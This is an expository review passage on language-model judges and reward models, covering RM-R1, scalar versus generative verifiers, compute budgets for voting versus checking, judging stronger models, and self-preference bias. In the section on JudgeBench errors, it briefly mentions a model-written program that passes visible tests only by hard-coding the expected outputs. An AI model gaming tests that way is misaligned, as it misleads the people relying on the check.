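An example from Chen and colleagues shows how criteria can affect a verdict. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A lists eleven without explanation, and answer B explains seven. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose A because it was relevant, comprehensive and clear. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, at 40%, and chose B because it judged two of A's symptoms to be atypical. One of these was vision loss, but damage to the retina is a recognised complication of the disease.

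Rewarding only the verdict can also make a judge's reasons worse than they were before training. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team used RRM's training method to compare a verdict-only reward with their combined reward for verdicts and reasons. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of human reasons that the judge recovered fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Under the combined reward, the judge recovered 37.2% of the human reasons.

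During training, both judges were about equally good at choosing the answer people preferred, so the weaker reasons didn't lower accuracy there. They apparently did on JudgeBench, where the 30B judge trained on verdicts alone got 32 of the 42 coding pairs right and the one also trained on reasons got 40.

### RM-R1 on RM-Bench

RM-R1's largest lead over the scalar models of its time was on RM-Bench, where a comparison is "hard" if the wrong answer is written in a more elaborate style than the correct one, regardless of the question's difficulty. RM-Bench's math and code pairs resemble those in JudgeBench because Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had a correct and an incorrect answer.

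| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 78.0% | 69.2% | 54.9% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 75.6% | 58.7% | 67.5% | 63.6% |
| RM-R1-32B, from the chat model | 86.3% | 80.5% | 70.4% | 80.2% | 66.8% |
| RM-R1-32B, from the R1-distilled model | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 91.8% | 74.1% |

The best RM-R1 model led the scalar model by 21.8 points in the hard setting and by 16.2 points in the normal setting, where the compared responses have matching styles. Resistance to elaborate formatting therefore accounts for only part of its lead.

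The base model made a large difference in mathematics. The R1-distilled version scored 11.6 points higher than the version built on the chat model, and even the 14B distilled version, at 90.5%, beat the 32B chat version. On chat tasks and RMB, the 32B chat version did slightly better. The distilled models had learned mainly to solve problems, and that seems to help them judge answers, as in Tan and colleagues' comparison of solvers and judges.

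Later reasoning judges improved on these results. *ReasonGRM* (2025) reports 81.8% in the hard setting for another 32B model. *Think Twice* (2025) reports an average of 85.9% over the three settings for a 14B model, compared with 83.9% for the best RM-R1. It also notes that small reasoning judges can trail even weak scalar models, citing a 7B judge that averaged 64.3% over three benchmarks.

RM-R1 achieves its accuracy by writing a long judgment for every pair, which takes time. Chen and colleagues suggest having the model being trained write its next batch of answers while the judge evaluates the current one. If writing takes 60 seconds and judging takes 50, each cycle then takes about 60 seconds instead of 110, though the amount of computation stays the same.

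### Scalar models with better data

Two months after RRM and RM-R1, Skywork-Reward-V2 showed that a judge can perform well without generating any text. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained scalar models of up to 8B parameters on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People checked a small part of the data, using search engines to verify facts and running code where needed. Language models labelled more pairs using those human decisions as examples. The reward models were trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

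The version based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.4% on PPE Correctness and 86.5% in RM-Bench's hard setting, almost 10 points above the best RM-R1, which is four times its size. Scalar models in general are therefore not limited to the older Skywork model's 54.9%. Training Qwen3-8B on the same data produced a much weaker judge, which scored 70.1% in the hard setting and 75.1% on PPE Correctness. It is unclear why the Llama version gained so much more.

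JudgeBench shows where a strong scalar model still falls short. Wang, Mu and colleagues published the scores for RRM and RM-R1.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (scalar) | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| RRM-32B | 79.9% | 70.4% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| RM-R1-32B, R1-distilled | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

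o3-mini was scored under a stricter rule, which tests each pair in both orders. This may explain part of the scalar model's 9-point lead over o3-mini in knowledge, but it can't explain o3-mini's leads of 14 points in reasoning and 21 in coding. RRM and RM-R1 both did worse than the scalar model in coding despite their long reasoning. Their coding scores don't correspond to whole numbers of the 42 pairs, so they are probably averages over several runs.

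## Spending compute on judging or on more answers

The compute that a reasoning judge uses could instead go into generating more answers. If a program can tell which answers agree, a developer may not need a judge and can take the most common answer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared taking a majority vote over many solutions with generating fewer solutions and having a generative reward model check each one several times, using the same total compute. Voting did better at most practical compute budgets, and checking did better only after voting had stopped improving. Earlier studies had compared the two methods at the same number of solutions, which leaves out the compute used for checking. On that basis, checking needs only a quarter as many solutions to match voting.

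### One budget, several ways to spend it

In these experiments, the same model (or a fine-tuned copy of it) writes S solutions to a problem and then checks each one V times. A check is a chain of reasoning that ends in "Yes" or "No". The score of a solution is the average probability of "Yes" over its V checks, and the solution with the highest score wins. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, the total cost, counted in solutions, is

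C(S, V) = S(1 + λV).

Majority voting uses no checks, so its compute is just S. For models fine-tuned to check solutions, Singhi and colleagues set λ to 2 because they allowed 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution. For models that were only prompted to check, the two limits were equal, so λ was 1. The compute figures are approximate because they are based on these limits rather than measured lengths.

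With λ = 2, a budget of 260 is enough for any one of the following. The last column assumes a hard problem that the model solves 10% of the time.

| Solutions | Checks per solution | Cost | Chance that at least one solution is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 0 | 260 | almost 100% |
| 52 | 2 | 52 × 5 = 260 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 6 | 20 × 13 = 260 | 88% |
| 4 | 32 | 4 × 65 = 260 | 34% |

If the wrong solutions are spread across many different answers, the correct answer can win a vote among 260 solutions with only 10% of the votes. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, that answer will almost always win, however many solutions the model writes. A judge could still pick the correct answer, but with 32 checks per solution the model writes only four solutions, and there is only a one-in-three chance that any of them is correct.

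### When checking overtakes voting

Singhi and colleagues used 128 problems from MATH, 64 from the hardest part of GPQA, and problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. For the 8B Llama model, they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and 32 checks per solution. The two small models learned to check from examples that GPT-4o wrote with access to the official solutions.

The table gives compute as a multiple of what majority voting needed to reach its best score.

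| Model and problems | Checking matches voting | Checking beats voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, GPQA | not reported | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model), prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

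Voting with the 8B Llama levelled off at around 128 solutions, so at large budgets checking is compared with a method that no longer improves. Most of the gains are small for so much compute. Even if the percentages are percentage points rather than relative gains, 1.7 points on 128 problems is about two problems, and 2.5 points on 64 problems is fewer than two.

Checking helped more on difficult problems. On the hardest level of MATH, 32 checks per solution raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting. On AIME 2024, the success rate almost doubled, even though the model had learned to check only MATH solutions. Presumably the most common answer is less often correct on hard problems, so a judge has more chances to pick a correct answer that voting would miss.

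The two larger models needed only four times the compute to match voting. This is partly because λ is lower, so a solution with 32 checks takes 33 units of compute instead of 65. Better checks probably explain some of the rest. When the 8B Llama did the checking, the fine-tuned version matched the prompted one with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute. Singhi and colleagues expect checking to become more compute-efficient as models get better at it. The QwQ-32B result fits that expectation, although QwQ-32B was the only reasoning model they tested.

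### Dividing the budget between solutions and checks

For developers who do use checks, Singhi and colleagues found the best split between solutions and checks at each compute budget C on MATH, and fitted power laws to the results. For the 8B Llama, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks per solution. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for the 70B Llama. They summarize this as solutions growing 1.5 to 2 times faster than checks, referring to the ratio of the exponents.

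In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested an adapted version of this rule on answers written by Llama-3.1-70B, with eight language models as judges. The rule came within 0.05 points of the best possible split on MATH-500, but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA, where extra checks helped much more. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points on MATH-500, but raised it by up to 4.8 points on GPQA.

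The difference depends on which answers the extra calls accept. On MATH-500, a single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. The majority of nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. If half of the answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 64.7% to 64.1%, so eight more calls make the selection slightly worse. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and further calls mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, nine calls lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%.

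Iyengar concludes that no fixed rule works everywhere and recommends measuring the judge's errors on a small labelled sample first. Splits planned this way came within 0.1 points of the best split on both sets.

### Votes weighted by a scalar model

A developer can also combine voting with a judge that uses much less compute. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5B scalar model to score solutions, then added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. An answer reached by two solutions that score 0.7 each would beat one reached by three that score 0.3 each, by 1.4 to 0.9.

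On AIME 2025, with 32 solutions per problem from a 32B reasoning model, a plain majority vote got 66.6% of the problems right. Choosing the highest-scoring solution did worse, at 60.8%, because a few wrong solutions got very high scores. The weighted vote reached 68.8%.

Giving all 32 solutions a scalar score added 2% to the compute spent on generating them. Having Heimdall, a 32B generative judge, check each solution once would have added more than 150%. For the same running time, hybrids of voting and scalar scores were up to 15.3% more accurate than Heimdall, even though Heimdall's method also took the votes into account. At its best setting, two checks per solution, generative checking overtook the hybrids once the budget exceeded roughly what it takes to generate 35 solutions.

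### Proofs and open-ended answers

Majority voting needs answers that a program can group. Two solutions to the counting problem agree if both end in 33. Proofs of a theorem can't be grouped by how they end, because they all end in the same statement whether or not their arguments are valid, and two valid proofs may have no step in common. Essays and advice have no final answer to count.

Even when a problem has a final answer, matching it doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) lists common faults in model-written proofs, such as assuming the conclusion, testing only a few small cases, and inventing a plausible lemma.

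Choosing among proofs depends entirely on the judge. *ProofVerifier* (2026) includes a selection test with 48 candidate proofs for each of 18 competition problems. For each problem, a knockout tournament takes 47 comparisons, a round robin takes 1,128, and scoring each proof separately eight times takes 384 judgments. Mahdavi and colleagues got the best results for the compute they used by combining tournaments with repeated scoring of individual proofs.

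Taking more votes from a lenient judge does not make up for its leniency. Mahdavi and colleagues had a 30B Qwen3 model vote five times on each of 204 proofs for problems from 2025 competitions. With one prompt, it accepted almost every correct proof, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt with the same number of votes raised that share to 58%, and the model still accepted 87% of the correct proofs.

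Training with GRPO raised the share for the first prompt from 23% to 54%. But when the same judge assessed solutions with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to reject carelessly written proofs, such as those with missing justifications, without getting much better at checking the mathematics.

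### Longer thinking, more votes or a larger judge

A judge's verdict on a pair has only two possible values, so one can always take a majority vote over verdicts, even when the answers are proofs. This gives a developer three ways to spend more compute on each pair. A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations (FLOPs) for every token it writes. If a judge writes T tokens per judgment and votes k times, the total is about

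2 × P × T × k,

not counting the cost of reading the prompt. Doubling the length of the thinking, the number of votes or the size of the model costs about the same, but each helps with different errors.

Majority voting corrects only errors that vary between samples. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time. If each vote has an independent 80% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. If the judge always gets the same 20% of pairs wrong, three votes still give 80%. Trained judges seem closer to the second case, since 32 votes added less than a point to the scores of DeepSeek-GRM and J1-Llama-70B on PPE Correctness. Longer thinking gives the judge room to complete a derivation that it otherwise couldn't, and a larger model may have stored facts that a smaller one lacks.

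In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared these options using small Qwen3 models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They tested the models on RewardBench, presenting every pair in both orders. The last column shows compute on the Reasoning section, relative to the same model without thinking.

| Judge | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Relative compute |
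|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, no thinking | 46.6% | 65.8% | 1 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 60.1% | 86.9% | 2.9 |
| 4B, no thinking | 60.1% | 77.1% | 1 |
| 4B, no thinking, several votes | 61.7% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| 4B, no thinking, seven examples in the prompt | 69.4% | 79.2% | 8.7 |
| 4B, thinking | 78.8% | 96.1% | 2.5 |

Thinking improved the 4B judge by an average of 10.5 points across all four sections with 1.8 times the compute, while voting added 0.9 points with three times the compute. In the Reasoning section, thinking changed 16.6% of the judge's verdicts from wrong to right and 1.7% from right to wrong. It made almost no difference in ordinary chat, so Jayarao and colleagues suggest using it only for difficult comparisons.

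The gain on Chat Hard contrasts with RRM-32B's loss there. Unlike DirectJudge, the Qwen3 models were not specifically trained as judges, so such training might provide part of the gain they get from thinking.

The 1.7B judge with thinking beat the 4B judge without it by almost 10 points in the Reasoning section and tied with it on Chat Hard, but trailed by 12.5 points on Safety. The published FLOPs don't establish which judge used less compute, because the figures for reading the prompt are identical for all three model sizes. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller judge used about 1.2 times as much in the Reasoning section (2.9 × 1.7 / 4). So for roughly equal compute, thinking raised scores on mathematics and code more than a larger model did. Thinking was not enough for the 0.6B judge on Chat Hard, where it scored only 46.6%, no better than guessing.

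Thinking may also add more overhead in practice than these compute figures suggest. The figures include the compute used to read the question and both answers, which is the same with or without thinking and makes up most of the total without it. If we count only the compute the 4B judge used to write its output, thinking took about seven times as much in the Reasoning section. A model can read a prompt in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time, so thinking increases the delay by more than the total FLOPs suggest.

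### Ten judgments per pair on JudgeBench

RewardBench is fairly easy, so a similar comparison on hard pairs is useful. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 350 JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o. Its method, Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique, uses only prompts. The judge must explain the topic to a non-expert, look for gaps in its explanation and simplify it before choosing an answer. It does this ten times independently. In a final call, the same model reads all ten judgments, compares their strengths and weaknesses, and gives one verdict.

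| Method | Accuracy | Output tokens per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 64.6% | 5 |
| One judgment with the teaching prompt | 74.0% | about 480 |
| Majority of ten such judgments | 77.7% | about 4,800 |
| Ten judgments and a critique | 78.6% | about 5,500 |

Morandi compares each verdict with the correct label and doesn't report testing both orders of the answers, so these scores are not comparable with those of Tan and colleagues. As with Qwen3, most of the gain came from letting the judge write before deciding. The first 480 tokens added 9.4 points, and the next 4,300 added 3.7. Morandi's preliminary tests suggest that about 3 of the 9.4 points came from asking for the verdict in a fixed format, which a program could read more easily.

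It is unclear how much the critique adds. The gain of 0.9 points is three pairs, but Morandi also reports that the critique was right on 18 of the 24 pairs where it disagreed with the vote, which would be a net gain of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points.

The paper's token counts aren't quite consistent either. It reports that the full method uses 47 times as many output tokens as the plain verdict, but going from 5 tokens to 5,500 is more than a thousandfold increase. That figure is closer to the ratio of all logged tokens, including input. The input count of 245 tokens also looks too low, since the prompt contains two answers averaging more than 560 tokens each. The delay grew less, from 1.2 seconds to about 13, because the ten judgments can run at the same time.

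Morandi read the 75 pairs that the full method still got wrong and sorted them into four groups of about equal size. In one group, a program passes the visible tests only because it has the expected outputs written into it, and the judge missed this in all ten judgments. The other three groups involve, respectively, a wrong step in a long calculation, a fact on which the model was uncertain, and a wrong answer that was longer or more polished than the correct one. Morandi suggests letting the judge run code or search the web, or taking the ten judgments from different models.

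### Token counts across different judges

A judge that writes more is not necessarily more accurate. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 judges on 652 pairs of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. One conversation in each pair has a deliberately inserted flaw, such as the assistant contradicting something it said earlier. A judge scores a point only if it names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The researchers then calculated Elo ratings for both the judges and the pairs.

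Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with a rating of 1959 and wrote an average of 1,723 tokens per comparison. GPT-5.5 came second with 1867 and used 934 tokens. Several judges in the middle of the ranking wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens. Among the judges on the efficiency frontier, Claude Opus 4.7 used the fewest tokens (549) and was rated 1510. These ratings predict that Gemini would be right 93% of the time on a pair that Opus 4.7 would get right half of the time.

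GPT-5.5 ranks as high as it does partly because it wrote the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, and Gemini stayed first. The task also differs from judging hard pairs, because most of the inserted flaws concern how the assistant handles a conversation, and a judge can find many of them by reading carefully.

A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more, because providers charge different amounts per token. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, was rated 1695 and cost $0.0023 per comparison, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

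The ranking compares different models, so it can't show what any one of them would gain by thinking longer. Two Claude models provide a closer comparison. Opus 4.6, which has a fixed thinking budget, was clearly a better judge than the newer Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it thinks. Tang and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.7 often settles on a verdict too early. They tried four revised prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but none made it as good a judge as Opus 4.6.

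## Judging the answers of stronger and equally strong models

A developer who wants to check the answers of the best available model has no stronger model to use as a judge. This can lower the judge's accuracy, as it did when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged pairs of its own answers on JudgeBench. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers. The judges accepted most correct answers regardless of which model wrote them, but they missed a far larger share of the mistakes when a strong model had written the answer than when a weak one had.

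### Two rates instead of one score

The 15 models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning about short texts or graduate-level science. Every model answered each problem 64 times, and the average share of correct answers across all models was used to measure the problem's difficulty.

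Each model then acted as a judge on a sample of eight answers per problem from every generator, half of them correct where possible. It saw one answer at a time, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". Zhou and colleagues report two rates for each judge:

- the acceptance rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge calls correct;
- the rejection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it calls incorrect.

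A judge that calls every answer correct has an acceptance rate of 100% and a rejection rate of 0%. If 90% of the answers are correct, its overall accuracy is still 90%, so the two rates are more informative than accuracy alone.

### Hard problems and correct answers

The acceptance rate rose steadily as problems got easier, in all three subject areas. The rejection rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

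This seems to happen because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Two of the six balls Bob chooses from are the colour Alice moved, and the bags end up with the same contents if he picks either one, so the probability is 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, calculated 1/5 and marked the answer wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers contained an error in its own solution.

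On multiple-choice questions, this approach can be worse than guessing. Suppose there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then accepts none of the correct answers. If the wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it rejects only the half that differ from its own. The average of these two rates, 0% and 50%, is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The judges averaged below 50% on the hardest questions about short texts and science.

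### Coherent mistakes and contradictions

The strength of the generator mainly affected the rejection rate. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Harder problems can't explain this drop, because Zhou and colleagues compared the generators only on problems that each generator had got wrong at least once. The acceptance rate was mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger generators.

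Weak and strong generators tend to make different kinds of mistakes. Here are two invented wrong answers to the earlier question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. The correct answer is 33.

- **A contradiction:** There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. The 8 multiples of 12 are in both lists, so we must subtract them once. The total is 25 + 16 + 8 = 49.
- **A coherent mistake:** This is answer A from the earlier example, which subtracts the 4 multiples of 24 instead of the 8 multiples of 12. The total is 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.

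A judge can reject the first answer just by noticing that it adds after its own text calls for subtraction. The second answer's arithmetic is right, but its total follows from the false claim that the two lists overlap in the multiples of 24, so the judge has to question that claim.

Zhou and colleagues give a real example. Two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. Of the 36 combinations, 25 have two odd primes and one has 2 twice, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then counted the odd sums as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected this answer and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o overlooked the case in which both people choose 2 but made no other mistake, and its answer was 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer, even though it solved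 the problem correctly when judging Llama's.

To check whether this pattern was common, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search the generators' wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These flaws became less frequent as generators got stronger. That fits the explanation, but a more direct test would compare how often judges reject wrong answers with and without them.

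Other experiments suggest that a well-constructed argument can persuade a judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning DeepSeek-V3.1 had written to reach them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes judges that pass a flawed proof after either repeating the flawed step or silently replacing it with a valid argument of their own.

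Long reasoning helps judges only partly. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as reasoning judges. Unlike the other judges, these two rejected more wrong answers as the problems got easier. Their rejection rates still fell when the generator was stronger, though apparently by less than the other judges' rates did. None of the generators reasoned at length, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reasoning judge detects a reasoning model's mistakes.

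### From two rates to pairwise accuracy

These rates come from judging single answers, but they can be converted into accuracy on pairs. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects only 40% of wrong ones. Suppose also that it judges the two answers in a pair separately and that its errors are independent.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% | Right choice |
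| Accepted | Accepted | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% | Tie |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% | Tie |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% | Wrong choice |

The judge picks the correct answer outright in only 38% of pairs. Splitting the ties evenly adds half of 59%, for an accuracy of 67.5%. In general, with acceptance rate a and rejection rate r, pairwise accuracy is

(a + r) / 2.

If the errors were not independent, the number of ties would change but the accuracy would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues call this average "balanced accuracy", so we can read their results as pairwise scores.

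If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of the correct answers from each generator, it would judge 81.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's pairs correctly but only 56% of Qwen3-32B's. A judge that reads both answers together may do better.

### When a stronger judge adds little

Across all problems, models that solved more were better judges. The relationship was strongest for problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9, and largely disappeared for hard problems. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% when judging.

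Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their scores as judges on those problems differed by about 10 points. This gap must come from something other than the ability to solve the problems, such as how carefully the judge checks each step.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter answers, keeping only those the judge accepted. GPT-4o had little advantage on very easy problems, on very hard ones, or when the generator was strong. In these cases, neither judge raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 points. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's mistakes, and the small judge rejected more than GPT-4o.

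Filtering helped weaker generators more. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced Gemma-2-27B's lead over Gemma-2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the point at which a stronger judge stops helping may have shifted with newer models. But *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also found a small gap between cheap and expensive judges, with several cheap judges within 5 points of frontier models at passing or failing proofs.

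### Models that check their own work

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared how well models judge their own answers, those of related models, and those of other families. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured verifier gain, which is

the share of accepted answers that are correct − the share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and the judge again accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Then 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.24) = 70.4% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 10.4 points. If the judge rejected only 17% of wrong answers instead of 40%, the gain would shrink to about 3 points.

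Models gained the least from judging their own answers and usually the most from judging those of another model family. The contrast was especially clear for the two families of strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

Post-training, which included GRPO, made the Qwen models accept more of their own wrong answers than the corresponding base models did, but it also made them better at judging answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues point out that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models' solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model's first check has therefore already missed any mistakes left in a finished answer, and a second check by the same model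 is likely to miss them too.

A 2026 benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science shows the same weakness in frontier models. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its votes were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so counting them did little to identify the bad proofs. (Gemini 2.5 Pro was also worst at finding errors in its own olympiad proofs, according to *Hard2Verify* (2025).)

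Critiques by a different model separated correct from incorrect proofs well, with an AUC between 0.854 and 0.896. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct proof scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. This is a kind of pairwise accuracy, although the two proofs may be for different problems.

The benchmark also measured what this was worth in solved problems.

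| Method | Solved, out of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 162 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 165 | 55% |
| Selection between the two models' proofs | 213 | 71% |
| GPT 5.6 Pro | 204 | 68% |

The first three rows share the same set-up for writing proofs. Picking one of the two proofs at random would have given a correct proof for about 54.5% of the problems, so judging added more than 16 percentage points. This gain was possible only because the two models failed on different problems. At least 213 problems had a correct proof from at least one model, so both models solved at most 114.

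*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a similar advantage. On each of seven benchmarks, choosing among DeepSeek-V3.2's answers by consensus with models from other families worked better than having DeepSeek-V3.2 check its own answers. Part of the advantage may come from the other models' additional knowledge, since one of them may be able to solve a problem that DeepSeek-V3.2 can't.

Checking one's own work is more useful when the check produces new evidence. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work on a computer's command line, where they can run a program and look at the result. The agents checked almost every completed attempt, and when they reported an error, they were right 92.7% of the time. Their accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete attempt and the final one. However, they still passed many wrong attempts and failed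 to repair many of the errors they found.

### Favouritism or inability

A judge can prefer its own wrong answer because it favours its own writing or because it can't detect the mistake. A judge that favours its own writing would reject the same mistake in another model's answer, while one that can't detect the mistake would accept it from any model. Hiding the author or disguising the style could reduce favouritism but wouldn't help a judge that can't find the error.

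Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B judging without reasoning preferred its own wrong answer in 86% of such pairs, averaged over seven opponents. Most of these opponents were much weaker, and a weak model rarely solves a problem that the 72B model gets wrong, so some of the averaged percentages come from very few pairs. Against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer in 53% of pairs.

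The next table shows how often five judges preferred their own wrong MATH500 answers at three levels of reasoning. The last column uses a different judge of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Judge | No reasoning | Step by step | R1-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama, 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen, 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen, 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
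| Qwen, 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

Reasoning helped every judge, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning brought most of the improvement for the two smaller Qwen models. The distilled models are harder to compare with the others because they judged their own answers, which contained different mistakes. Judges could declare a tie, and a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie, so a lower percentage doesn't always mean more correct verdicts.

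These percentages don't show whether a judge favours its own wrong answers or just can't tell that they're wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by keeping the question and the correct answer but replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge votes for both wrong answers equally often, it isn't favouring itself. The table gives the average probability that a judge voted for the wrong answer. The figures in the third column are approximate because they come from subtracting the published difference.

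| Judge and test | Own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | about 34% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | about 25% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | about 43% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | about 42% | 23.3 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, so most of it came from the judges' general difficulty with questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it. Some of these results come from small samples, such as 20 MATH500 problems for Qwen2.5-72B.

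Roytburg and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning with this control. The remaining preference shrank in some cases but seemed to grow for the Qwen models and on MMLU. The improvement in the previous table may therefore come mostly from better judging in general, with little change in favouritism. The judges were ordinary models told to reason step by step, so the result may not apply to models trained for long reasoning.

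Even the remaining preference may have a cause other than favouritism. A judge may miss its own mistake because it repeats the same error when judging, while another model's mistake on the same question may be easier to spot. When Roytburg and colleagues limited the comparison to models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise. But two answers can reach the same wrong result by different reasoning, so one mistake may still be easier to spot.

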